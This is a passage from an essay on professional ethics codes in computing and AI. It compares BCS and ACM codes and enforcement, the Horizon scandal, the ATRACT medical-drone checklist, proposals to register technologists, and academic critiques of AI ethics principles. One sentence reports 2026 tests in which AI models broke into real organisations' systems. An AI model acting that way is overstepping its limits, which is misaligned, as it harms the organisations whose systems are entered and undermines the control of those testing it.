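The trial shows that a recorder can help investigators reconstruct an accident, but not how much it improved their conclusions, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. The recorder's designers also ran the trial. Witnesses to a real accident may be frightened, injured or worried about their jobs.

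### A checklist for a medical drone

ATRACT, a British research project, is developing a drone to help military medics decide which casualties to treat first. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues published the project's ethics framework, *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, online in February 2026, while development was still under way. An appendix, *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist* by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, adapts the Ministry of Defence's five principles for AI and adds sections on benefiting people, justice and avoiding harm.

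The team completes the checklist separately for each work package, which is a defined part of the project. For each of the eight sections, it enters a date and marks "yes", "partial", "no" or "not applicable". Detailed written answers provide a record that others can audit.

Many of the items are specific to the drone. Medics must be able to override its recommendations, and users should be able to trace which data and model produced them. The team should record false positives and false negatives. The team must also ensure that the drone has no lethal autonomous mode and consider whether flying it could reveal the medics' position to an enemy. A badly wounded civilian should take priority over a less seriously wounded allied soldier.

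Repeating the questions for each work package would also suit the care-home robot. The team might mark privacy "not applicable" for the arm before an engineer mounts a camera on the gripper to help it grasp cups. A dated entry would show that the earlier answer no longer held. Repeating the questions also fits ACM's principle 2.5, which calls for frequent reassessment.

The summary's one serious weakness is that "yes" means only that the team has completed a section. A team could describe a dangerous fault in detail, leave it unrepaired and still mark "yes". Several items also lack a threshold. For instance, the checklist requires the drone to perform fairly but sets no limit on the difference in error rates between groups of casualties. The care-home team would need to add a result and a threshold to each entry.

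### Evidence of use and of reduced harm

There is some evidence that people use these instruments. Boden and colleagues report that the 2016 edition of BS 8611 incorporated the principles of robotics. Tribonix, which makes the exoskeleton, took part in the mock accident with a recorder fitted to its product. In a presentation minuted by the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD, 2024), ATRACT's Peter Lee said that the team would complete its checklists at regular intervals. This was a plan, and the published checklist is blank, so neither shows what the team changed as a result.

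Much of this evidence comes from people who designed the instruments. Winfield, for example, contributed to the principles, IEEE 7001, the black box, the teddy bear assessment and the mock accidents. This is natural in a small field, but the instruments would have stronger support if there were evidence from an unconnected manufacturer, such as a report that an assessment had led it to cancel a product.

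Evidence of reduced harm is much harder to obtain, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose care robots seriously injure one person per 100 robot-years, and ethical risk assessment halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 robot-years with the assessment and as many without it. A trial in one care home would be far too small. It could count near misses, ignored alarms and complaints about privacy, which are more common, but a reduction in these would not prove that injuries had decreased.

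Larger studies would need a shared record of accidents. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues thought that a care home in England could report a robot accident to the health and social care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, but doubted that either had the expertise to investigate it. They called for records of every accident and near miss, which would at least provide statistics on how many happen and of what kind.

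## The case for codes: sanctions and judgement

BCS wants public registers and penalties so that a technologist who behaves badly has something to lose. The ACM code puts more weight on helping people decide well when no rule settles the matter.

### The Horizon scandal

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran Post Office branches, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. The evidence was often a shortfall shown in Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon had bugs that could make it show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2024, Parliament quashed most of the convictions that still stood.

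BCS uses the scandal to argue for licensing practitioners. In remarks published by Business Biscuit, a BCS representative promised immediate disciplinary action against any member the investigations found at fault, but added that "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them". The representative wanted the government to make chartered status a licence to practise in key areas of computing, such as AI. Practitioners would have to renew it regularly, and anyone who lost it would be barred from practising in those areas, like a doctor who has been struck off.

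An engineer who vouched for Horizon in court while knowing of relevant bugs would have breached clause 3e of the BCS code, on honesty about a system's performance. But the law already required at least as much. Expert witnesses in England must tell the court about anything that could undermine their opinion, and in 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to do so. The Post Office's solicitors were licensed, and their regulator has since opened investigations into some of them. A licence for programmers would probably not have prevented the prosecutions by itself.

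In a case like Horizon, a regulator's power to investigate might matter more than the penalties it can impose. A branch manager on trial might have learned an engineer's name from a witness statement and complained to BCS, if the engineer was a member, but BCS could not have made Fujitsu hand over its fault records. The General Medical Council, by contrast, can demand documents when it investigates a doctor. BCS's proposals concentrate on who should register and do not ask for a similar power.

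### Registration for high-impact roles

BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) calls for professional registration to be "an essential condition" of all public sector technology roles, including those held by contractors. BCS considers a public register especially important for high-impact roles, including those that involve critical infrastructure, sensitive personal data such as medical records, or automated decisions that can determine access to essential services.

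The lead engineers of the repair agent and the care robot would probably both hold high-impact roles under this definition, because tenants mention illnesses in their repair requests and the robot has information about which medicines residents take. But many housing associations and care homes are charities or private companies, so the requirement might apply to these engineers only if a public body paid for the work.

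BCS is less clear about how many people would have to register. Its formal recommendation covers every public sector technology role, but in a fuller explanation BCS applies it "first and foremost" to lead and senior professionals. The narrower version is easier to defend because so few British IT specialists belong to BCS. Other bodies also keep registers, but a department that required registration for every post now would still have to turn away most applicants.

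BCS compares technologists with doctors, lawyers, engineers and accountants. Engineers are a poor comparison, since most engineering work in Britain requires no licence and chartered status is voluntary. Doctors are a better one, but a patient usually knows which doctor made a decision, whereas hundreds of people may contribute to a system like Horizon. An error can also result from two pieces of code that each worked as intended. Starting with senior staff partly solves this problem, because they answer for the people they supervise.

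### The YouGov survey

BCS paid YouGov to poll 2,202 adults online on 6 and 7 August 2025. YouGov weighted the answers to represent the UK's adult population. 82% agreed that professionals in AI roles with a high impact on people's lives should have to hold chartered or registered status, and 85% agreed that IT professionals working on systems that affect the public should have to join a public register and follow an independent code, "like doctors or lawyers".

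The wording of the poll is a bigger concern than sampling error, which is only about two percentage points. People tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, and a comparison with doctors makes registration sound normal. The published results also include no question about drawbacks, such as higher fees for public bodies or fewer job applicants. BCS describes the support as "irrefutable", which is too strong for a single poll of this kind.

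BCS has an interest in the result, because a registration requirement would bring it subscriptions and influence. It keeps the register that it recommends to government, and its membership fell in the year of the survey. YouGov's involvement makes it unlikely that BCS distorted the numbers, but BCS commissioned the research and chose how to present it.

Respondents were much less united about who should be in charge. YouGov asked who should be responsible for high ethical and technical standards in IT and let respondents choose more than one answer. 50% chose an independent professional body such as BCS, 46% the government, 42% employers and 41% a dedicated digital or AI regulator. People who support a register therefore do not necessarily want BCS to run it.

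In the same survey, 52% of respondents already had at least a fair amount of trust in IT professionals to act in the public's interest on major systems, while 37% had little or none. Three-quarters said they would trust a professional more if that person were on a register and bound by a code, but only 21% said "a lot more". Respondents were predicting how they would react to a hypothetical professional, and a register could raise trust without making any system safer.

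### How BCS and ACM handle complaints

Anyone may complain about a BCS member. According to BCS's *Dealing with a breach of the code*, people who know of a breach should email the details to customer services so that the institute can investigate. BCS members must report a breach, whereas ACM only asks its members to consider doing so.

The BCS code names only one penalty, expulsion. Under BCS's *Members' Regulations* (2022), an elected member of the institute's Council loses their seat if its Disciplinary Committee, or another committee the trustees set up, finds them guilty of "dishonourable or unprofessional conduct". A separate section of the trustees' regulations sets out the detailed disciplinary procedure. BCS says the working group that reviews the code each year also checks whether this procedure is fair, proportionate and enforceable.

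ACM set out its own procedure in more detail in 2022. A complaint should identify the parts of the code that the member allegedly violated, and should normally arrive within 180 days. The chair of the Committee on Professional Ethics decides whether to pursue it, and can start a case without a complaint. At any point, the chair may offer the member a way to put things right, which ends the matter if the member accepts. Otherwise, ACM's chief executive can appoint staff or committee members to interview people, read documents and recommend what to do. ACM aims to finish this inquiry within six months.

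The chair then decides whether the member broke the code and recommends a penalty. The options include a letter of admonishment, counselling, community service, a ban from conferences or from publishing with ACM, suspension and expulsion. A member who disagrees can have a hearing before ACM's Council, which must first find that a violation more likely than not occurred and that it shows a lack of integrity or gives other reasonable cause for action. Three-quarters of all Council members must agree. The chair may instead offer a hearing before three Council members, two of whom must agree.

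ACM finished revising its enforcement policy in March 2024, so some of these details may have changed. Appeals used to go to ACM's president but now go to an ACM committee, whose decision is final. A member who appeals must submit new material or other substantial information within 30 days.

The procedure gives the accused member considerable protection, but it suits some kinds of wrongdoing much better than others. Under the 2022 rules, the chair and chief executive could decline or postpone a case that was already the subject of legal action or a government investigation, or in which another organisation had a greater interest. A dispute about faulty software in a prosecution would already be the subject of legal action, and another organisation would arguably have a greater interest in most disputes between engineers and employers. The 180-day limit, which the chair may choose to waive,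 is another obstacle, because people outside a company may take years to learn that an engineer hid a fault.

ACM also expects complainants and witnesses to keep proceedings confidential, and may treat a breach as a violation of the code. They can discuss the case with a lawyer, or with close family who promise to keep it confidential. Someone who complains about a dangerous product therefore has to be careful about discussing the case publicly while ACM considers it.

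### How many complaints there are

BCS does not appear to publish the number or outcomes of the complaints it receives. ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023), published in Communications of the ACM, gives yearly averages for complaints since 2018, and ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* covers misconduct in its journals and conference papers. The *2025 Ethics Report* of the American Physical Society (APS) provides a comparison from outside computing.

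| Body and type of case | Complaints | What the body has published about them |
|---|---|---|
| BCS, code of conduct | No published figure found | No published outcomes found |
| ACM, code of ethics | 5–10 a year | 2–5 a year merit investigation; no outcomes |
| ACM, harassment at events | 10–15 a year | 5–10 a year merit investigation; no outcomes |
| ACM, publications | 82 in the 2025 financial year | Yearly counts of violations; anonymous examples with penalties |
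| APS, all ethics complaints | 33 in 2025, up from 17 | Yearly count |

ACM investigates roughly one complaint under its code of ethics a year for every 20,000 to 50,000 members. A likely reason for the low rate is that few people who suffer from bad software know who wrote it, whether that person belongs to ACM, or that ACM accepts complaints. ACM also dismisses complaints that lack enough information, and outsiders often have little. Very good behaviour by members is a possible but less likely explanation.

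ACM received 376 complaints about publications from 2017 to 2025. It had resolved 183 of them and found violations in 115 of those resolved (63%). Of the 82 new complaints in 2025, 62 concerned authorship, including plagiarism. Software can check for copying by comparing two papers in seconds, and reviewers notice when someone has copied their work. ACM also controls places to publish, which researchers need. It barred one conference organiser for 25 years for manipulating the reference lists of papers.

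One of these cases concerned AI. Several undergraduates used generative tools to write a paper's reference list and did not check that the works existed. Their professor, a co-author, admitted failing to oversee them. This duty of oversight is very close to the one in clause 3c of the BCS code. ACM barred the professor from its publications and events for a year, but the same ban would not punish an engineer in industry who never publishes.

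ACM's ethics committee is small for a body that might regulate a profession. Wolf, who chaired the committee, lists 21 members in *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, which covers the year to June 2024. As far as the committee knew, four of them worked in industry. Members attended "dozens of meetings" on complaints, but the report doesn't give the number of complaints for the year. The committee had no budget for investigations, although ACM says it spends significant sums enforcing its policies as a whole.

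### Bodies with public decisions and binding AI rules

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) publishes its disciplinary decisions, usually with the name of the member or firm. Its mandatory standard on the use of AI in surveying took effect on 9 March 2026. Firms must keep a register of the risks of the AI systems they use and tell clients in writing when they will use AI in a service. Surveyors must judge whether the output is reliable and record their reasons when it materially affects the work.

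A surveyor who lets a language model write a valuation without checking it has broken a specific RICS rule. BCS would judge a member who did something similar under its general clauses on care and competence. RICS also regulates firms, so unlike BCS it can act against a company that gave its surveyors no time to check. But RICS has an easier task, because its standard is for people who use AI in a well-understood service. The standard would give little help to an engineer deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

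Other bodies fall between these two. The Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code of conduct in April 2026, partly because of the rise of AI (ICE, 2026). Anyone can complain about a member of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), and a disciplinary committee deals with complaints found to have substance. ACS's *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints* lists the society's code as under review.

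ACM considered publishing more about its own cases. Under a 2023 draft policy, it would have released yearly totals for each category of complaint and a short description of every serious violation, and it could have told the member's employer. Communications of the ACM reported that a law firm that reviewed the draft concluded that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant". Regulators with statutory powers usually have more legal protection when they publish findings, which is an argument for giving such powers to whoever keeps a register of technologists.

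### Whether expulsion matters

The main objection to relying on sanctions is that an expelled BCS member can keep working, often for an employer who never learns of the expulsion. Such a light penalty is unlikely to deter an engineer whose employer is offering a bonus for an early release.

BCS replies that government could change this without passing a licensing law. Public bodies employ many technologists and buy systems from companies that employ many more, so they could require registration in job advertisements and contracts. BCS points to the Government Economic Service, which sets a benchmark for economists' posts in the civil service. An economist who does not meet it can still work elsewhere.

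Surveying suggests that a professional body's sanctions can have force when clients insist on registration. British law does not require surveyors to belong to RICS for most of their work, but mortgage lenders generally accept valuations only from valuers registered with RICS, so expulsion ends that part of a surveyor's career. Lenders have a financial reason to insist on registration, since a bad valuation costs them money. A government department has less financial reason to do so, because a faulty benefits system mostly harms claimants.

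The reply also works less well for AI than for other public sector software. A department that wants a chatbot will often build it on a model from an American company. It can require the British contractor's lead engineer to be on a register, but it is very unlikely to refuse the model because the people who trained it are unregistered. BCS's proposal would therefore regulate the people who adapt AI systems for public services, but leave out most of those who make the underlying models. That could still be worthwhile. In the invented repair project, for example, the contractor and the client make the decision to put the agent in charge of gas reports, whoever trained the model.

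### A profession of AI assurance

The UK government has begun with a smaller group, the people who work in AI assurance. They test and evaluate AI systems to show whether each is safe, trustworthy and working as intended. According to its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), about 12,500 people worked in this field in Britain, in a market worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. The quality of their services is unclear. Individual assurers can get certificates, but the national accreditation service, UKAS, has not accredited any of the organisations that issue them.

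The government considered three remedies: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because standards for methods were still too new and firms' services too varied. But it thought setting up a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature", and asked for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework first. Auditors of AI systems might be the first specialists to have a certification scheme, since auditing is relatively mature.

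In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, to do this work. According to BCS, the other member organisations are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The remaining members are two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. Emma McGuigan chairs the consortium, and the trade association techUK leads a separate group of industry advisers.

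In its initial one-year term, the consortium should produce the voluntary code, the skills framework and requirements for the information an assurer needs from a client. It also has to make recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession. The code is meant to cover behaviour, independence and accountability. BCS calls a professional register "a likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code, and the registration process is also due in the first year.

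By December 2026 the consortium was about halfway through its term. BCS lists all these outputs as first-year deliverables but has not posted a draft of the code on the consortium's page, so it is too early to judge the content.

Independence will be the hardest part of the code to write. A company that wants its AI system tested usually chooses and pays the tester, who then has a reason to be lenient. A code can forbid testers to give in to that pressure, but clients will still be free to choose someone outside the scheme. Registration would change that only if insurers, regulators or public buyers refused reports from unregistered testers. The consortium's members also have interests in the outcome, since BCS registers professionals, BSI sells certification and UKAS accredits certifiers, but this work has also taught them a great deal about running such schemes.

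### Codes as guides to judgement

ACM's case for its code depends less on punishment. In the preamble, it tells members to answer ethical questions through "thoughtful consideration of the fundamental ethical principles". It expects several principles to apply to a single problem, and their weight to vary from case to case.

The argument for this approach is that nobody can write rules for every situation in advance. Suppose a professional body had forbidden cameras in care home bedrooms. The rule would protect residents' privacy, but would also stop a resident with a history of bad falls from choosing a camera that could summon help. An exception for consent would raise the question of residents with dementia, who may be unable to give it, and a further exception would raise more questions. At some point an engineer has to understand what the rule was for. Technical change adds to the problem,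 since a rule about cameras would not cover a sensor that reconstructs the same scene from radio waves.

ACM faced such a problem when it debated whether to name offenders. Its committee started from the code's principles on honesty, fairness, privacy and avoiding harm, which conflicted. Publishing a harasser's name could protect people at the next conference. But Communications of the ACM reported that even confidential disclosures had leaked, communities had shunned offenders beyond the official penalty, and mere suspicion of an investigation had damaged careers. ACM also wants most offenders to "learn their lesson" and return as useful members.

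Under the committee's draft, how widely ACM disclosed a violation would depend on the harm. After a minor violation, ACM would generally tell only the people directly involved. After a serious one, it could warn the leaders of the affected community, and if someone remained a danger, it would inform those at risk. The draft allowed exceptions after consultation and required a review after four years. Another committee could have started from the code's principles and chosen more or less openness, but the principles gave this committee a list of interests to account for and made it harder to consider only ACM's legal risk.

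Defenders of codes also argue that a code gives an employee a stated reason to decline a request. Suppose the housing association tells the project lead to leave the two misreported gas leaks out of the paper. The lead can reply, "My professional body requires me to disclose this system's limitations." The discussion is then about a published standard that the lead did not invent and that a manager can look up, whereas "I'm not comfortable with that" might start an argument about the lead's personality. The employer can also give way without admitting to bad intentions.

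This benefit does not require anybody to be punished, but it does depend on how many engineers have accepted the same duty. If every engineer who could do the work had accepted it, the employer would gain nothing by replacing the one who objected. Very few have, so a manager can usually give the task to somebody else. The argument also assumes that people remember the code when they need it and that it changes their decisions, which experimenters have tested.

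ACM has worked to make its code easier to use. Wolf describes a planned series of twelve articles on applying it and workshops for people with little confidence in ethics, based on the Proactive CARE procedure. The committee was also exploring how the code might apply to non-members. That aim makes sense if the code is a guide, but not if it is a basis for penalties, which can apply only to members.

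### Where the two cases conflict

A disciplinary committee needs rules clear enough that a member could have known they were breaking one, while a guide to judgement needs principles broad enough for situations its writers never imagined. "Due regard" for other people's wellbeing works well as a guide to judgement but is too vague to work well as a disciplinary rule. The vagueness does little damage as long as expelled members lose only some letters after their name. If expulsion could end their careers, members would be entitled to know what the phrase requires, and BCS would come under pressure to replace it with detailed rules. Members might then follow those rules and stop thinking about anything the rules didn't cover.

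Stronger penalties could also frighten the people a code should protect. An engineer who takes evidence of a dangerous fault to a journalist may well have breached clause 3d of the BCS code, on confidential information. At present, an employer gains little by complaining to BCS. Under compulsory registration, the same complaint could threaten the engineer's livelihood, and a company with good lawyers would have a new way to silence its critics. BCS should therefore add a clear exception for whistleblowers to its code before it asks the government to make registration compulsory.

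The two approaches can be combined to some extent, as medicine shows. Doctors exercise judgement, and tribunals discipline them even though not every case has a single right answer. A tribunal can ask whether the doctor's conduct fell seriously below the standard that patients and colleagues could expect. BCS has the beginnings of such a test, since it expects members' judgements to be "reasonably justified".

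This test would leave room for disagreement about the repair agent. One project lead might test on copies of the suppliers' websites and another might use a supplier's test account from the start. Both could justify their decisions, but a lead who had never considered the suppliers could not. The committee would examine how the member reached the decision, so records of reviews and warnings would be important evidence. The danger is that engineers would start to write these records mainly to defend themselves.

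Publishing anonymized decisions would strengthen both arguments. Members would be more likely to believe that penalties exist, and they would learn from real examples what due regard or extraordinary care means in practice. ACM already does this for cases involving its publication rules. In one, a researcher suggested a former doctoral supervisor as a reviewer, unaware that ACM treats that relationship as a permanent conflict of interest. ACM still imposed a penalty, but took into account that its rule was stricter than other publishers' and that the two had not worked together for years. Neither ACM nor BCS seems to publish similar decisions for its code of conduct.

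BCS may have to reconcile the two approaches in a single code. Wolf lists work with BCS, starting in June 2024, on potentially adopting the ACM code, although BCS was still displaying its own in September 2026. If BCS adopted the ACM code, a British disciplinary committee might have to decide whether an engineer had taken "extraordinary care" over a machine-learning system. If BCS also persuaded the government to require registration, the engineer's job could depend on the committee's decision.

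## The case against relying on codes

Most critics of AI ethics have written more about the principles that companies, governments and research groups publish than about professional codes. Their objections also apply to the BCS, ACM and IEEE codes, some more strongly than others.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, made the most systematic case by comparing AI development with medicine. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published statements on AI ethics, and many had settled on principles much like the four classic ones of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt warned against taking comfort from this agreement, arguing that AI developers have none of the other things that make principles work in medicine: common aims and duties to patients, a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles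 into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

### How AI development differs from medicine

Doctors disagree about what health is, but they start from the patient's interests, and many have a fiduciary duty to act for the patient's benefit rather than their own. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Mittelstadt thinks this makes ethical decisions competitive rather than cooperative. In the invented repair project, the lead works for a software company whose client is the housing association, but the tenants would be the ones living with an unreported gas leak.

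This is still broadly true in 2026. The European Union's AI Act does not oblige engineers to put the people affected first. ACM and IEEE members promise to treat the public's interests as paramount, but few developers are members. The lack of a patient may matter less than Mittelstadt suggests. A structural engineer's client is rarely the person who would die if the bridge collapsed, yet structural engineers have well-established safety norms.

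Medicine's norms developed over centuries, often after scandals. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses including the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt saw no comparable turning points in AI and found the ACM and IEEE codes short, theoretical and lacking in specific advice.

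AI has since had failures that might become turning points, such as the 2026 tests in which models broke into real organisations' systems. One specific norm has already followed, since Anthropic now wants outside testers to check for internet access before every evaluation. But that is a company's rule for people who test its own models, and the BCS and ACM codes contain nothing so precise. Medicine's history also supports self-regulation less than one might expect, because the Nuremberg Code comes from a court's judgment and a commission set up by Congress wrote the Belmont Report.

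Mittelstadt's third difference concerns the steps from a principle to a requirement. Everyone on the care-home team accepts the principle of safety. From it they derive the norm that the robot should not knock anyone over, and then a requirement, such as a top speed of 0.5 metres per second. Their agreement on the principle does not justify the number. Someone has to defend choosing 0.5 rather than 0.25 with facts about the residents, such as whether they use walking frames or carry hot tea, and another team could accept the same principle and choose differently. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and a stock of earlier cases to help with such choices.

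AI and robotics have many methods, including BS 8611, IEEE 7001 and ACM's Proactive CARE questions, but little proof that they reduce harm. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) repeats that there is little evidence of ethics frameworks changing the design of AI systems, but it cites Mittelstadt's 2019 paper for this, so it should not count as a second, independent finding. More usefully, it cites surveys in which AI developers generally understood some of the ethical implications of their work but reported pressure to put performance and innovation first, and a better method will not help teams that have no time to use it.

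The law has done more to hold organisations accountable than to hold individuals accountable. The AI Act provides for fines on companies, but ACM and IEEE still cannot stop a member from working. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, which is similar to BCS's proposal for registration, but most countries have not introduced such licensing.

### Vague terms and hidden disagreement

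Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argued that words such as "fairness" and "wellbeing" are so ambiguous that a company can define them to suit a product it has already designed. Mittelstadt called them "essentially contested concepts", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for ideas with reasonable but conflicting interpretations. When everyone signs a statement in favour of fairness, their disagreement about what it means stays hidden until somebody has to build a system.

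Suppose the repair agent marks urgent requests on two estates, each of which sends in 1,000 requests. On the older estate 200 are truly urgent, and on the newer one 100. On both estates the agent catches 80% of the urgent requests and wrongly marks 5% of the others. Tenants on both estates face the same error rates, which seems fair, but the marks are less reliable on the newer estate. There, 80 of the 125 marked requests are truly urgent (64%), compared with 160 of 200 (80%) on the older estate. As long as the estates differ in their share of urgent requests and the agent raises some false alarms, the team cannot equalise both the error rates and the reliability of the marks. ACM's principle 1.4 requires members to be fair but does not specify which of the two to equalise.

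A code can be useful without settling which measure to use, because it can oblige the project lead to choose one, give reasons and tell the client. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which proposes a procedure for auditing AI systems inside a company, uses declared principles as a standard for auditors to test a system against before release. Auditors need such a standard, which is also a reply to Munn, who would put more effort into auditing and less into principles. Many duties in the codes are also specific. For example, an engineer who claims experience they lack has breached clause 2b of the BCS code on any reading.

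Vague wording in a code is much less of a problem when somebody publishes reasoned decisions about what it means. Lawyers routinely work with vague standards. "Reasonable care" is no more precise than "due regard", but judges have given it content over generations by deciding cases and publishing their reasons. BCS and ACM do not seem to publish reasons for their decisions on complaints under their codes of conduct, so each member has to interpret the words more or less alone.

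### Codes as a legal standard of care

O'Hara (2026) observed in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* that there is "no legal demand to be ethical". But the law does require developers to take care, and a code could help a court decide how much they should have taken.

American law makes relying on codes of ethics difficult, as *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, explains. If a home inspector misses a serious defect, the jury asks what an ordinary reasonable person would have done, and it may decide that the industry's usual checklist was careless. If a doctor injures a patient, the jury asks only whether the doctor followed practices the profession accepts. A code of ethics can therefore shape a doctor's legal duties, provided it reflects what doctors actually do, but it has little effect on a home inspector's.

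In the leading case on whether software developers are professionals, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), a federal judge in New Jersey held that they lacked the marks of a profession, including a licence to practise, a demanding code of ethics and a system of discipline. According to Communications of the ACM, every court to consider the question has refused to recognise developers as professionals. Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* says, slightly more cautiously, that American courts have "almost universally rejected" the idea of software malpractice.

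No court seems to have based its standard of care on the BCS, ACM or IEEE code in a reported case, although a settlement or an unreported ruling could easily escape notice. In computing, the claim that codes can supply a legal standard is still a claim about what courts might do.

The article in Communications of the ACM argues that courts should treat software as a profession because developers, like doctors, do vital work in which some failures are inevitable and experts can reasonably disagree. A robust code would develop afterwards, once it had legal consequences, although many people in computing assume that a stronger code has to come first and that legal recognition will follow.

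This proposal could leave third parties worse off. If no maker of care robots tested its fall alarm with the network down, a jury applying the ordinary rule could find the whole industry careless. Under the rule for professionals, an injured resident would have to show that the maker did less than was customary in the industry, even though the custom was poor. ACM's "extraordinary care" would not help the resident unless developers generally took such care already.

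English courts are less rigid and judge anyone who claims a special skill by the standard of a reasonably competent person with that skill. A judge could therefore in principle treat the BCS code as evidence of good practice without first deciding whether programming is a profession. The clauses on competence and on honesty about a product's performance would probably help the judge more than the one on wellbeing.

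### Ethics washing

Ethics washing is the use of ethical language, principles or committees to look responsible without changing much in practice. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, described how companies had used the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, argued that voluntary commitments discourage binding law by suggesting to legislators that industry can govern itself. Hagendorff also compared 21 sets of AI guidelines. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17, but only two discussed protecting whistleblowers, without whom outsiders may never learn that a company has ignored its guidelines.

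Munn's example is a council of outside experts that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI work. The council would have had no power to veto a project.

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) looked for the same pattern in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 the company used "ethics" seven times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. Wilfley and colleagues connect this with companies' preference for procedural words such as "safety" over more political ones.

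Word counts are weak evidence of ethics washing, though. A company can discuss discrimination or fraud at length without calling it ethics, and preventing injury is an ethical aim whatever the company calls it. A company engaged in ethics washing would presumably mention ethics more than 16 times in ten years. The figures fit better with the view that OpenAI's staff think about these problems mostly in terms of risk.

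In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) offers an explanation that applies even when people are sincere. As competition grows, a company keeps its review procedures but they lose their influence on decisions, which Frimpong calls "ethics suppression". Reviewers have less time, can only advise, or share responsibility with so many other departments that nobody clearly has the authority to stop a release. The study covers Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and draws on governance documents, public statements and reports. It cannot show that competition was the cause, because all four companies compete intensely and it includes no company under less pressure for comparison. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would affect a conscientious ACM member as much as a cynical one, since a member who sincerely intends to seek review "at all stages" may still have only two days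 before the launch.

The charge of delaying regulation applies more to company principles than to professional codes. BCS wants the government to impose more requirements on technologists, although it would gain members if that happened. Voluntary principles have not always prevented legislation, either. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed four principles for trustworthy AI. Five years later the European Union adopted the AI Act, whose preamble refers to the group's guidelines. This example shows that such principles can lead to a law, though not that they have never delayed one.

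Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that where legislators are reluctant to act, codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protection can provide some accountability in the meantime. Katyal does not oppose regulation. The argument is strongest when codes are combined with whistleblower protection, because a code gives whistleblowers a standard to cite and legal protection makes it safer to do so.

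Munn also complains that principles divert immense amounts of money and effort from more effective work. This may be true of some governments and companies, but it is hard to believe of ACM, whose ethics committee has no budget for investigations. Bietti also warns against the opposite error, "ethics bashing", in which critics treat moral philosophy itself as a public relations exercise. Critics need some ethical reasoning to explain what was wrong with the companies' behaviour.

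### Individual duties and business decisions

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark analysed seven public statements on ethical AI, including ones from OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an association of large technology companies and other groups. The statements opened design decisions to ethical scrutiny but never gave business decisions the same attention. They also assumed that somebody would build the systems. Only the Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups helped to draft, raised the possibility of not deploying a system, and it only asked companies to consider this. Greene and colleagues thought the statements resembled professional codes, which often list individuals' responsibilities without examining the business that employs them.

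The BCS code fits this description because it expressly excludes the employer's business. Suppose an investor insists on launching the repair agent before winter, the project lead gives in, and the agent then classifies a gas leak as routine. BCS could investigate the lead but not the investor. Mittelstadt argued that focusing on unethical individuals distracts from unethical organisations and business models, and called for an ethics of AI businesses as well.

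This criticism fits other texts less well. ACM's principle 2.5 can rule out deploying a system, and the Icelandic institute IIIM refuses military projects altogether. Defenders of codes can also reply that duties on individuals and duties on companies work together, since a law that makes a company liable for concealing a fault still depends on an engineer who is willing to reveal it. But the engineer takes a risk that the investor does not. Mittelstadt expected that putting the public before the company would often come "at a high personal cost", and a code that requires this of engineers without protecting them puts a heavy burden on them.

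### Three disputed questions of fact

Supporters and critics could agree about everything in the codes and still disagree about their value, because they make different assumptions about three factual questions.

- **Does exposure to a code change people's decisions?** ACM's case for its code as a guide to judgement assumes that it does. Hagendorff and Munn think it does not, and both cite the same experiment with the ACM code.
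- **Do institutional checks do more?** A funder can withhold a grant and a conference can reject a paper, whereas a professional body usually acts only after a complaint. If these checks change research and codes alone do not, reformers should spend their effort on the checks.
- **Can individuals act against an employer's wishes?** If an engineer can refuse an assignment or report a danger and keep their job, a code may affect what a company does. If not, even an engineer who knows the code and agrees with it may have to choose between following it and staying employed.

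## Whether reading a code changes decisions

Hagendorff and Munn both base part of their argument on a single experiment. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) showed the ACM code to some software developers but not to others, and found no significant difference between the two groups' decisions. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with the BCS or IEEE code, so this is the most direct evidence on professional codes in computing. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and research on company codes and honesty oaths suggests that any effect would be modest at most.

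### The experiment with the ACM code

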